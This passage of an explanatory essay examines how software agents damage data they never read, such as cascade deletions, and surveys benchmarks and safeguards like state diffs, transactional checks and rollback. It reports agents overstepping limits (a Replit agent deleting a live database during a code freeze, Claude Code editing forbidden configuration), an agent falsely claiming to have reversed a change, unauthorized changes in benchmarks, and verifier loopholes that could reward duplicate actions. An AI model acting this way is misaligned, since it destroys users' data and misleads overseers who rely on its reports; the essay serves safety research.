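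If the same 12 customers had no invoices, every output in the table would be identical, so the agent would do the same thing, and this time it would be right. To tell the two cases apart, the agent needs a query whose answer differs between them, such as a count of the 12 customers' invoices, which would return 340 in the first case and 0 in the second.

The damage also depends on which deletion rule the designer chose. If the rule blocked the deletion of customers who have invoices, the attempt would fail with an error that mentions the invoices. The agent would still start out unaware of the invoices, but it would learn about them before any were lost.

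The extra query is usually worth the company's time. Suppose one deletion in 50 removes records nobody meant to lose, restoring them takes ten hours, and the query takes a minute. Skipping the query then adds an average of 12 minutes of restoration work per deletion. But if the agent's training rewarded it for removing the right customers quickly, and no test checked the invoices, running the query reduced its reward and losing invoices had no effect on it, so the agent had a reason to learn to skip the query.

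### Other ways to reach unread state

The agent chooses a command based on what it has read, but the database or operating system applies the command to everything that matches, whether or not the agent has read it. A cascade rule is one of several ways this can cause damage.

Wildcards are patterns that stand for many files at once. An agent might see the first 50 of 900 files in a folder and delete everything whose name ends in ".log", including an audit record it had not seen. Links between files cause similar trouble, because a link's name needn't reveal what it points to. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a backup program that followed a link and copied the contents of a private credentials file into the backup folder.

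Working in the wrong environment is a harder mistake for an agent to notice. Software teams usually keep a test copy of a live system, often with the same table names. If a setting connects the agent to the live database, its commands and their outputs can look exactly as they would in the test copy. To catch the mistake, the agent has to check which server it is connected to, and it may have no reason to check if everything seems to work.

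When an agent changes a shared credential, it can break programs other than the one it is working on. Suppose a program can't log in to a database, so the agent sets a new password and updates the program's settings. The program now works, but three others that used the old password can no longer log in. The agent hasn't read their settings or anything else that mentions them.

When an agent renames a column or moves a file that another program reads, that program can fail. Al Hasan and Biswas record a case in which an agent reorganized a workspace while moving a service and broke dependencies throughout the workspace. If the other program runs only at night, the failure may come hours after the agent has reported success and stopped.

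### When the agent loses what it has read

Reading the relevant records once may not be enough in a long task. Suppose the agent discovers the 340 invoices early on, then works on something else until its context window is nearly full. The software that runs it replaces the early messages with a summary: "Checked customer records. Next step: remove inactive customers." The agent no longer knows about the invoices, and the summary suggests that somebody has already checked.

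Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *DUDE, WHERE'S MY STATE?*, define how much an agent has to remember at a given point in a task. They group together all the possible histories after which the remaining work should go the same way. If there are $N$ groups, the agent must retain at least

$$\log_2 N$$

bits of information to be sure of getting the rest right. If the agent must later delete only those of the 12 customers who have no invoices, there are $2^{12}=4{,}096$ possible answers to remember, which takes 12 bits. If it may delete the customers only as a group, and only when none of them has an invoice, one bit is enough. The summary above preserves neither answer.

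Follow-up experiments tested whether missing information causes mistakes, using four language models and artificial tasks with known answers. In one task, the model stored values and later had to recall them, but the software kept only the four most recent results in view. When the needed value was out of view, the model answered correctly 11.3% of the time. Restoring the value raised accuracy to 100%, while adding an irrelevant value of the same length instead lowered it to 0%.

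The 100% is unsurprising because the restored value was the answer. A second task is a better test. The model had to find the larger of two earlier results, one of which was missing, and it could be right by luck if the missing one was smaller. Restoring the missing result raised accuracy from 64% to 100%, while supplying an irrelevant value raised it only to 71%. The models could evidently compare the results and failed only because one was missing.

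A larger memory doesn't help if it keeps the wrong things. Mehrotra and colleagues gave an agent a task that involved adding earlier results together, with enough memory for all 16 results it might need. Accuracy was 41% when the memory kept the most recently used results, and 93% when it kept the 16 that could still matter. Restoring what the first policy had discarded closed the gap.

Errors also spread to later steps. In one 64-step run, 19 answers were wrong because an input was missing, and another 26 were wrong because the model correctly used an earlier wrong answer. An agent that records a wrong fact in its notes could make its later commands wrong in the same way. Agents also do not always reread what they have lost. In 88 attempts to reconstruct a missing result, the model succeeded in 69 and stopped too early in the other 19.

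These experiments measure wrong answers rather than side effects. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a real coding run in which a tool showed the agent only part of a file, leaving out a line that the correct fix would have changed. The agent edited the file anyway, and the next test failed. That failure at least revealed a problem. If the hidden line had mattered only to somebody else's program, the agent's own tests might well have passed.

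It is also unclear how much lost information contributes to failure in everyday work. Across 3,592 real coding runs, agents failed more often on tasks that required them to remember more, but the association was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for run length and task difficulty. This does not rule out an effect, because the researchers estimated memory demand from what agents reread and reused rather than measuring it directly.

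### When the state changes after the agent reads it

Suppose the agent lists the 12 inactive customers at 10:00, and customer 7 logs in and places an order at 10:05. At 10:10 the agent deletes the 12 customers by number, including customer 7. Deleting every customer who is inactive at 10:10 would spare customer 7, but it could also delete someone the agent never listed. Deleting only customers who are on the list and still inactive avoids both mistakes, but it doesn't protect the invoices.

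Notes can also go out of date. In one report that Al Hasan and Biswas analyse, a user said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had relied on an eight-day-old project notes file. The agent concluded that the login system was broken and proposed deleting working code to rebuild something that already existed. It could have checked the current code but hadn't. The user doesn't mention any instruction that the agent ignored, so this seems to be a clear case of ignorance, though the agent didn't carry out its plan.

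### Ignorance and disregard in the same incident

An agent can also cause damage by disregarding an instruction. It could have prevented such damage by following a sentence already in its context window, whereas preventing damage caused by ignorance of the state would have required another query.

The best-known incident was at least partly a case of disregard. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, which sells AI tools for building software, deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the system. Al Hasan and Biswas say that the agent had run unauthorized commands. It may also have misjudged what the database contained or which database it was using. But if notice of the freeze was in its context window, it had enough information to leave the database alone without knowing more about the contents.

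A September 2025 report describes an agent that both disobeyed an instruction and failed to check the system it was changing. A developer asked Claude Code to patch a live service hosted by Cloudflare and told it, "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code." The agent changed a configuration file anyway, after which the system failed to start. According to the developer, it then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. The agent also added a software library without checking whether Cloudflare's system could run it, and the service crashed. The instruction allowed adding code, so this second failure came from not checking, and counting the incident only as a broken instruction would miss it.

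A third user asked Claude Code to set up cloud infrastructure for a 35-megabyte development dataset. The agent did not check the size of the data, the prices or what the user already had. It chose a $375-a-month database meant for large companies and duplicated services that already existed. The user found out six months later from a $2,400 bill for something that should have cost about $30. No instruction forbade this, and all the missing information was available. The agent completed the request, which is probably why the mistake went unnoticed for so long.

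These are the users' own accounts. Public reports rarely include a full record of the session, so outsiders usually can't confirm what was in the agent's context window when it acted.

### What 547 reported failures can show

Al Hasan and Biswas collected such reports systematically, starting with 16,586 issues (public problem reports) from the GitHub pages of 13 AI coding systems. Three language models voted on which issues seemed relevant to safety, narrowing the set to 789. Human reviewers then removed setup errors, feature requests and ordinary bugs, which left 547 failures that happened during normal use.

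The reviewers, who could give a failure several labels, found system degradation in 75.1% of the failures, data loss in 31.1% and a security breach in 18.5%. They rated 326 of the 547 failures high or critical in severity. Bug fixing and system configuration, which both require permission to change things, accounted for over 65% of the failures.

The causes are more relevant here. The most common label, on 44.6% of the failures, was a failure to give the user's instructions enough priority. Three other labels are closer to ignorance of the state:

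| Contributing factor | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the system or the plan | 136 | 24.9% |
| Tools or services set up without checking the environment | 134 | 24.5% |
| Failure to retrieve the current state | 105 | 19.2% |

We can't add the shares because one failure can carry all three labels. Between 136 and 375 failures, or 25% to 69% of the total, have at least one of these labels. Even that range doesn't estimate how often agents were ignorant of files or data, since a false belief about a plan is not always a false belief about either.

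Some categories mix the two problems in their definitions. The study's category "contextual forgetting", found in 89 failures, covers agents that lose track of the workspace and so override limits the user set earlier. If a limit had dropped out of the context window, the agent could no longer read the instruction, so it did not disregard it. Reports of contextual forgetting fell from 22 in September 2025 to 5 in January 2026. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that longer context windows may explain the fall, but they can't confirm this because many reports don't record which model the user had.

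The study also can't show how often agents fail, because it contains no successful sessions. Much of the data comes from a few popular tools, such as Claude Code. People can report only the damage they notice, so damage to records that nobody was looking at is likely to be missing from the 547 cases or, like the cloud bill, to appear months late. The study therefore probably undercounts failures caused by ignorance more than those caused by disregard.

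### Damage alongside success

Benchmarks avoid part of this problem by checking for damage automatically after each run. Chen and colleagues started with 200 command-line tasks that had tests for correct completion. A language model reworded each task slightly, either leaving something unsaid or giving the agent more freedom, and wrote a second test to detect a particular harm. The researchers kept the case if an agent completed the task and caused the harm. Otherwise, the language model could revise the wording, for up to five attempts in all.

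This produced 1,046 cases, and the benchmark uses the 150 that two judge models rated highest. Four stronger agents that had played no part in building it completed 95.1% of the tasks on average, but in 58.2% of all runs they completed the task and also caused the harm. They completed it without causing the harm in only 37.0% of runs. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 44.7%.

These rates do not apply to everyday work, because every task in the benchmark had already led some agent to do harm. Human reviewers also judged only 21 of 25 sampled cases to be valid. Still, the results show that passing a task's own tests is very weak evidence that nothing else has changed.

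The tests examine only the final state, so they don't show how much of the harm came from unread state. In one example, the user asks the agent to append one file to another without adding the same text twice if the program runs again. The agent empties the second file afterwards. It knew about that file, which the request named, but assumed that the user no longer needed its contents. Other cases involve changes to unrelated files, which the agent may or may not have opened. To separate the cases, researchers would have to check each run's command history to see whether the agent had read an object before damaging it.

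In SABench, from *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), the agent knows almost everything about the state because the prompt includes the complete initial state. The 201 office tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorized, and any other change counts as collateral damage. Eleven models attempted every task once, for a total of 2,211 runs.

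Unauthorized changes occurred in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of those that met the user's goal. The second figure is inflated because the scoring counts the goal as met, whatever the agent does, on 45 ambiguous tasks where the agent should have asked a question first. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change. For example, when asked to answer a customer's complaint by email, four of the eleven models also commented on a related support ticket.

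The agents in SABench could see the ticket and still made unauthorized changes, so the results measure overreach and are useful here as a comparison. Unauthorized changes were about twice as common when the target was part of a series or thread (22.1%) or had related records in another tool (21.0%) as when it stood alone (9.4%). Links between records seem risky even when the agent can see them. Hiding the links might increase the risk, but SABench doesn't test this.

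It does test a policy of asking first. On 115 of the tasks, three models were told to ask before making any change that people outside the company would see or any change to something the user hadn't named. Runs with unauthorized changes fell by 52% to 71%, but the share of goals met also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. The policy would not have saved the invoices, because the agent in that example planned to delete only customers, which the user had named, and it could not ask about a deletion it did not expect.

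Researchers could measure the effect of not reading state by running each SABench task twice, first with the full state in the prompt and then with the same state available only through queries. Any increase in unauthorized changes in the second run would come from what the agents failed to read. The scoring would also have to change, because SABench counts only the changes an agent makes directly. The cascade rule deleted the invoices, so detecting their loss would require comparing the whole database before and after the task.

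## Recording, limiting and undoing changes outside the context window

Measuring an agent's impact from outside is often easy in software but difficult in a house, where nobody can copy a room and later restore it. A program can copy a database before an agent starts work, compare every row afterwards, and restore the rows that should not have changed. Because the comparison covers every table, it finds the 340 lost invoices even if neither the agent nor its user ever thought about invoices.

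Most databases let a program group its changes into a *transaction*, which becomes permanent only when the program commits it. Until then, the program can check the real effects and cancel the changes.

### Limiting the agent before it starts

The simplest precaution is to give the agent credentials that allow only what the task needs. An agent that can log in only to the test copy cannot change the live database by mistake, and one confined to a single folder cannot delete files elsewhere with a wildcard. Credentials take some work to set up. Somebody will notice if they are too narrow, because the agent will get a permission error, but there is no sign that they are too broad until something goes wrong.

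Narrow credentials may not protect the invoices. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, a cascade runs with the permissions of the invoice table's owner, not those of whoever deleted the customer. An agent with no permission to change invoices can therefore delete all 340 by deleting the customers. The company could change the rule to block the deletion of customers who have invoices, or let the agent delete customers only through a procedure that checks for invoices first and stops if there are any.

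Another option is to let the agent work on a copy of the data and inspect the result before running the same commands on the live system. This catches cascades and anything else that happens inside the database. It takes storage and time, and the copy contains customers' details, so it needs the same protection as the original. The copy also goes out of date, for example when customer 7 places a new order. If the copy lacks a rule that the live database has, the mistake appears only in the live run.

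A copy can do real damage if it is still connected to outside systems, such as the company's e-mail service. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) prevents this in its benchmark by redirecting all of an agent's network traffic to replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The replicas only have to behave like the real services for the requests that the benchmark's 224 tasks use, so a company would need to extend them to rehearse other work.

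A program can also list what a command would touch. The database stores cascade rules, so the program can follow them from the 12 customers and find the 340 affected invoices with a few queries. This method misses triggers (code the database runs automatically when a row changes) and any outside program that depends on the deleted rows.

The database should produce the list of changes, not the agent. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the SABench study, tested a prompt that told agents to list all their intended changes before making any. The share of runs with unauthorized changes fell from 24.3% to 13.0% for one model, while smaller reductions for two others were not statistically significant. Goal completion fell by 2 to 7 percentage points. Such a list can expose a planned change that the agent shouldn't make, but it would not have included the invoices.

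### Dry runs and confirmation

A dry run shows what a command would do without making the change permanent. For the customer database, a program can open a transaction, delete the 12 customers, compare all the tables with their earlier contents, and cancel the transaction. The cascade rule and most triggers run during the transaction, so this catches more side effects than a list of rules does. The program has to compare the tables because the database reports only "12 rows deleted".

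If a dry run performs a deletion inside a transaction and then cancels it, other users may have to wait while the transaction holds its locks. Cancelling also doesn't undo effects outside the database. If a trigger calls an e-mail service, the message is still sent. Other effects may not occur in the dry run at all, because PostgreSQL can postpone certain triggers until a transaction commits, and a cancelled transaction never does. It helps to record both the dry run and the real run, since comparing them shows which effects the dry run missed.

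Asking the user first works better after a dry run, because the question can then include the side effects. A user who asked to delete 12 inactive customers will probably approve "Delete 12 inactive customers?" but might refuse "Delete 12 customers and 340 invoices?" In the SABench study, a policy of asking first still left unauthorized changes in 5% to 12% of runs. The policy was only an instruction in the prompt, so agents could ignore it. A gate in the tool itself would block the command until somebody answered.

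### Prompting the agent to reason about consequences

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2025) have the agent draw a *causal influence diagram* before it acts. The diagram contains nodes for the agent's decisions, for factors outside its control, and for outcomes it should achieve or avoid, with arrows from causes to effects. The agent builds it by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, and a checker rejects structural errors such as loops. The diagram then goes into the prompt as text. Before each action, the agent works out where it is in the diagram and what might follow, and afterwards it can update the diagram with what it has learned.

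In one test, a user asked an agent to share the latest text message on a phone, which contained a verification code. Given an earlier safety prompt, the agent said it should not share sensitive information and then shared the code. Given a diagram that included a "privacy violation" outcome, it asked for consent.

An agent based on GPT-4o refused 80% of 35 risky phone tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the earlier prompt. Much of this increase came from updating the diagram, since the agent refused only 37% when it had to keep its original one. In 4,050 tests with harmful code, refusals rose from 31% to 47%, and the code's success rate fell from 54% to 42%. Updating the diagram made almost no difference in these tests because the danger was already in the request.

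The method roughly tripled the cost of each action. Using a cheaper model to draw the diagrams halved the cost in the code tests without making the agent less safe. Two of the models completed up to 14% fewer harmless phone tasks, mainly because they asked permission before reading messages.

These results are good evidence that the method helps agents respond to risks in text they have read. They provide little evidence about unread records, because the tests mostly rewarded agents for refusing dangerous requests, and a request to remove inactive customers is reasonable. A diagram might help if it included "linked records" as a factor, since that would give the agent a reason to count the invoices. But the agent draws the diagram, so it has to think of linked records itself. If it doesn't, a person reading the diagram can at least see that the factor is missing.

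### Comparing the state with what the user authorized

A state diff doesn't require the agent to think of anything. Pysklo and colleagues save every table before and after a run. If $T_0$ and $T_1$ are the sets of rows before and after, the added and deleted rows are

$$\Delta_{\text{add}}=T_1\setminus T_0,\qquad \Delta_{\text{del}}=T_0\setminus T_1.$$

A row that keeps its identifying key but has different contents counts as modified.

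Each task comes with a list of expected changes and a list of fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The agent fails the task if anything else changes, which Pysklo and colleagues call a closed-world rule. In our example, the diff contains 352 deleted rows and the user authorized 12, so 340 remain unexplained. The authorization didn't have to mention invoices, because the rule protects everything the list leaves out, whereas a feature query can protect only what somebody has named.

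The rule applies only to the stores that the program watches. *Agent-Diff* leaves out internal effects such as notifications and analytics, which is reasonable for a benchmark but could be a serious omission in a company. The program can also miss changes because of how it collects them. In MySQL, cascaded deletions have traditionally not fired triggers, so a log written by triggers could show 12 deleted customers and no deleted invoices. Saving both tables in full would reveal the loss, but would miss a row that the agent changed and then changed back, perhaps after another program had read it.

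False alarms are the other main problem. Each *Agent-Diff* run has its own database, so every change in the diff comes from the agent. In a live system, customer 7's new order would also appear in the diff, and the program would need a log of who made each change to tell the agent's changes from everyone else's.

### Blocking a mismatch before it becomes permanent

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes EffectMatch, a system that makes this comparison inside a transaction. The approved changes come from the user or from business rules, never from the agent, which could approve its own mistakes. EffectMatch runs the command, collects the actual changes, and commits them only if they match the approved ones exactly. For the 12 customers, it would find 340 extra deletions and cancel the whole transaction, so nothing would be deleted. It also records the rejection so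 that later steps don't continue as if the deletion had succeeded.

Each approval applies to one execution and one version of the task's state. If that state includes login dates, customer 7's login at 10:05 invalidates a deletion approval given at 10:00, so the deletion doesn't start.

In its coarse form, EffectMatch compares only the type of operation, the table and the number of writes. That would catch the invoices but not the deletion of the wrong 12 customers. Catching that deletion requires comparing individual rows.

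In tests on 12 business tasks, EffectMatch accepted every correct run and rejected all 39 combinations of a task with a planted fault, each tested three times. The researchers chose the faults, so the tests show that the mechanism works but not how many unexpected effects it would catch in an ordinary company. The main drawback is the preparation it requires. Before EffectMatch runs a command, it checks that it can observe or block every route by which the command could cause a lasting change, and it refuses to start if it finds a route it cannot classify. An incomplete setup therefore usually leads to a refusal, which is inconvenient but safe.

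### Loopholes in two benchmark verifiers

A check can confirm the requested change without confirming that nothing else changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) tested this in AppWorld, a benchmark that simulates everyday apps, and WorkArena, a benchmark that uses the business software ServiceNow. Both use programs called verifiers to check whether an agent has succeeded and to supply rewards for training. Abrich took correct runs, edited them by hand to add a change nobody had requested, and inspected the saved data before calling the verifier.

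| Unrequested change | Runs that made it | Runs the verifier passed |
|---|---|---|
| AppWorld: the last write, repeated | 15 | 6 |
| WorkArena: an extra field, with one check after submission | 36 | 36 |
| WorkArena: an extra field filled first, with a check after every field | 12 | 0 |
| WorkArena: an extra drop-down filled last, with a check after every field | 4 | 0 |
| WorkArena: an extra text or reference field filled last, with a check after every field | 8 | 8 |

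The six AppWorld failures came from two of the 16 task templates that Abrich audited. In one, the agent has to request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The verifier matches requests to coworkers by name, so it counts two requests to the same person as one. In the other, the agent could add the same song to a queue twice.

WorkArena has a check for changes to extra fields. A script in the web page sets a flag when one of these fields changes, but submitting the form loads a new page and usually erases the flag. Checking the flag after every field is filled in catches most cases, but a text field triggers the script only when the user leaves it. If the text field is the last one filled in, the user leaves it by clicking to submit the form, so the check can miss the change.

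After a simple repair that required the exact number of new payment requests or songs, the tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. With WorkArena's flag stored outside the page, its test rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. But each repair fixes only a flaw that somebody has already found. In one earlier agent run, the song task ended with music playing that nobody had requested, and both the original and the repaired tests accepted it. A closed-world comparison of the whole app would have flagged the music.

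By contrast, neither verifier wrongly passed any run in which Abrich had left work undone or entered a wrong value. The difference is informative, but the numbers don't estimate how often the verifiers fail, because Abrich designed the edits after reading their code.

Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the payment task, and their formulas would give a duplicate request the maximum reward. Agents repeated the call with identical contents in 29 of 249 earlier AppWorld runs that created a payment request, and 6 of those 29 runs left two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed the tests they were graded on, and Abrich didn't train an agent, so nobody has yet shown that training reinforces repeated requests.

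### Restoring an earlier state

If a diff reveals damage after the changes have become permanent, restoring a backup of the files on one computer may not fully undo it. For example, if an agent has updated a remote database and written a local report about it, restoring only the local files leaves them inconsistent with the database.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that saves and restores both together. The agent's local commands run in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the computer. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current commands to finish, freezes the sandbox, and saves its files and the memory of its running programs. After the first snapshot, it usually saves only what has changed.

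Planarian can't freeze a remote service that belongs to somebody else, so it sends the agent's requests through a proxy that records how to reverse each one. For a database command, the proxy saves the old contents of the affected rows, runs the command, and records which rows it changed, all in one transaction. A rollback reverses the remote changes in the opposite order and then restores the sandbox. The proxy refuses any request it can't reverse.

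The agent's context window still describes the abandoned work after a rollback. Planarian therefore adds a note about the restored state and what happened last time, so the agent doesn't rely on files that no longer exist or repeat the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues measured the extra time by replaying recorded agent runs. For comparison, they also saved a complete snapshot each time.

| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with complete snapshots |
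|---|---|---|
| 9 system administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 tasks on a remote database | 3% | Not compared |

The overhead is low partly because Planarian can take snapshots while the language model generates its next action. A faster model would leave less time to do this without delaying the task. On a 20-minute task, 3% is 36 seconds, which seems well worth it for an agent that can delete records.

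Planarian would bring back the invoices only if the proxy had saved them. A proxy that copied rows only from the table named in the command would restore 12 customers without their invoices. Whoever writes the proxy therefore has to account for cascade rules, even if the agent doesn't.

Planarian's guarantee also assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using. In a live database, customers keep placing orders, so restoring the whole database to its state at 10:00 would erase customer 7's order from 10:05. Reversing only the agent's changes keeps that order, but it can still overwrite a newer edit to the same row.

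### What a rollback leaves behind

Suppose the database also sends each deleted customer a farewell e-mail. The invoices and the e-mails then need different protection.

| Measure | 340 invoices | 12 farewell e-mails |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to delete invoices | May still disappear through the cascade | Go out |
| Dry run | Appear in the comparison | May go out during the dry run |
| Check before commit | Stay in the database | Stay unsent if the database queues them in a table |
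| Diff after the run | Appear as lost | Appear only if the diff covers the mail log |
| Rollback | Return if somebody saved them | Remain sent |

The e-mails to customers are safe only if the system queues them in a table and sends them after the check. Without a queue, the company can apologize, but it can't take back a message that customers have read. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment but doesn't undo any fees or missed deadlines. Another organization may also act on a change before anyone asks to reverse it.

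If a payment service accepts a request but its reply gets lost, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and trying again could pay twice. EffectMatch labels such a result *indeterminate* and stops the steps that depend on it until someone establishes what happened.

### Deciding which changes matter

A diff lists changes but doesn't show which are harmful. The authorized set is meant to identify those, but people disagree about what a request authorizes. In the SABench study, three people judged 106 changes without seeing the benchmark's labels. They reached no clear majority on 28. On the other 78, the majority agreed with the benchmark 72 times. The share of runs with unauthorized changes also depends on which changes count, falling from 15.2% to 7.6% when only those visible to people outside the organization are included.

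Losing the 340 invoices could be serious for a company that has to keep them for tax records. Another company might have chosen the cascade rule so that all of a customer's records are deleted together. The diff would be the same in both cases, so someone who knows the company's obligations has to decide whether to restore the rows.
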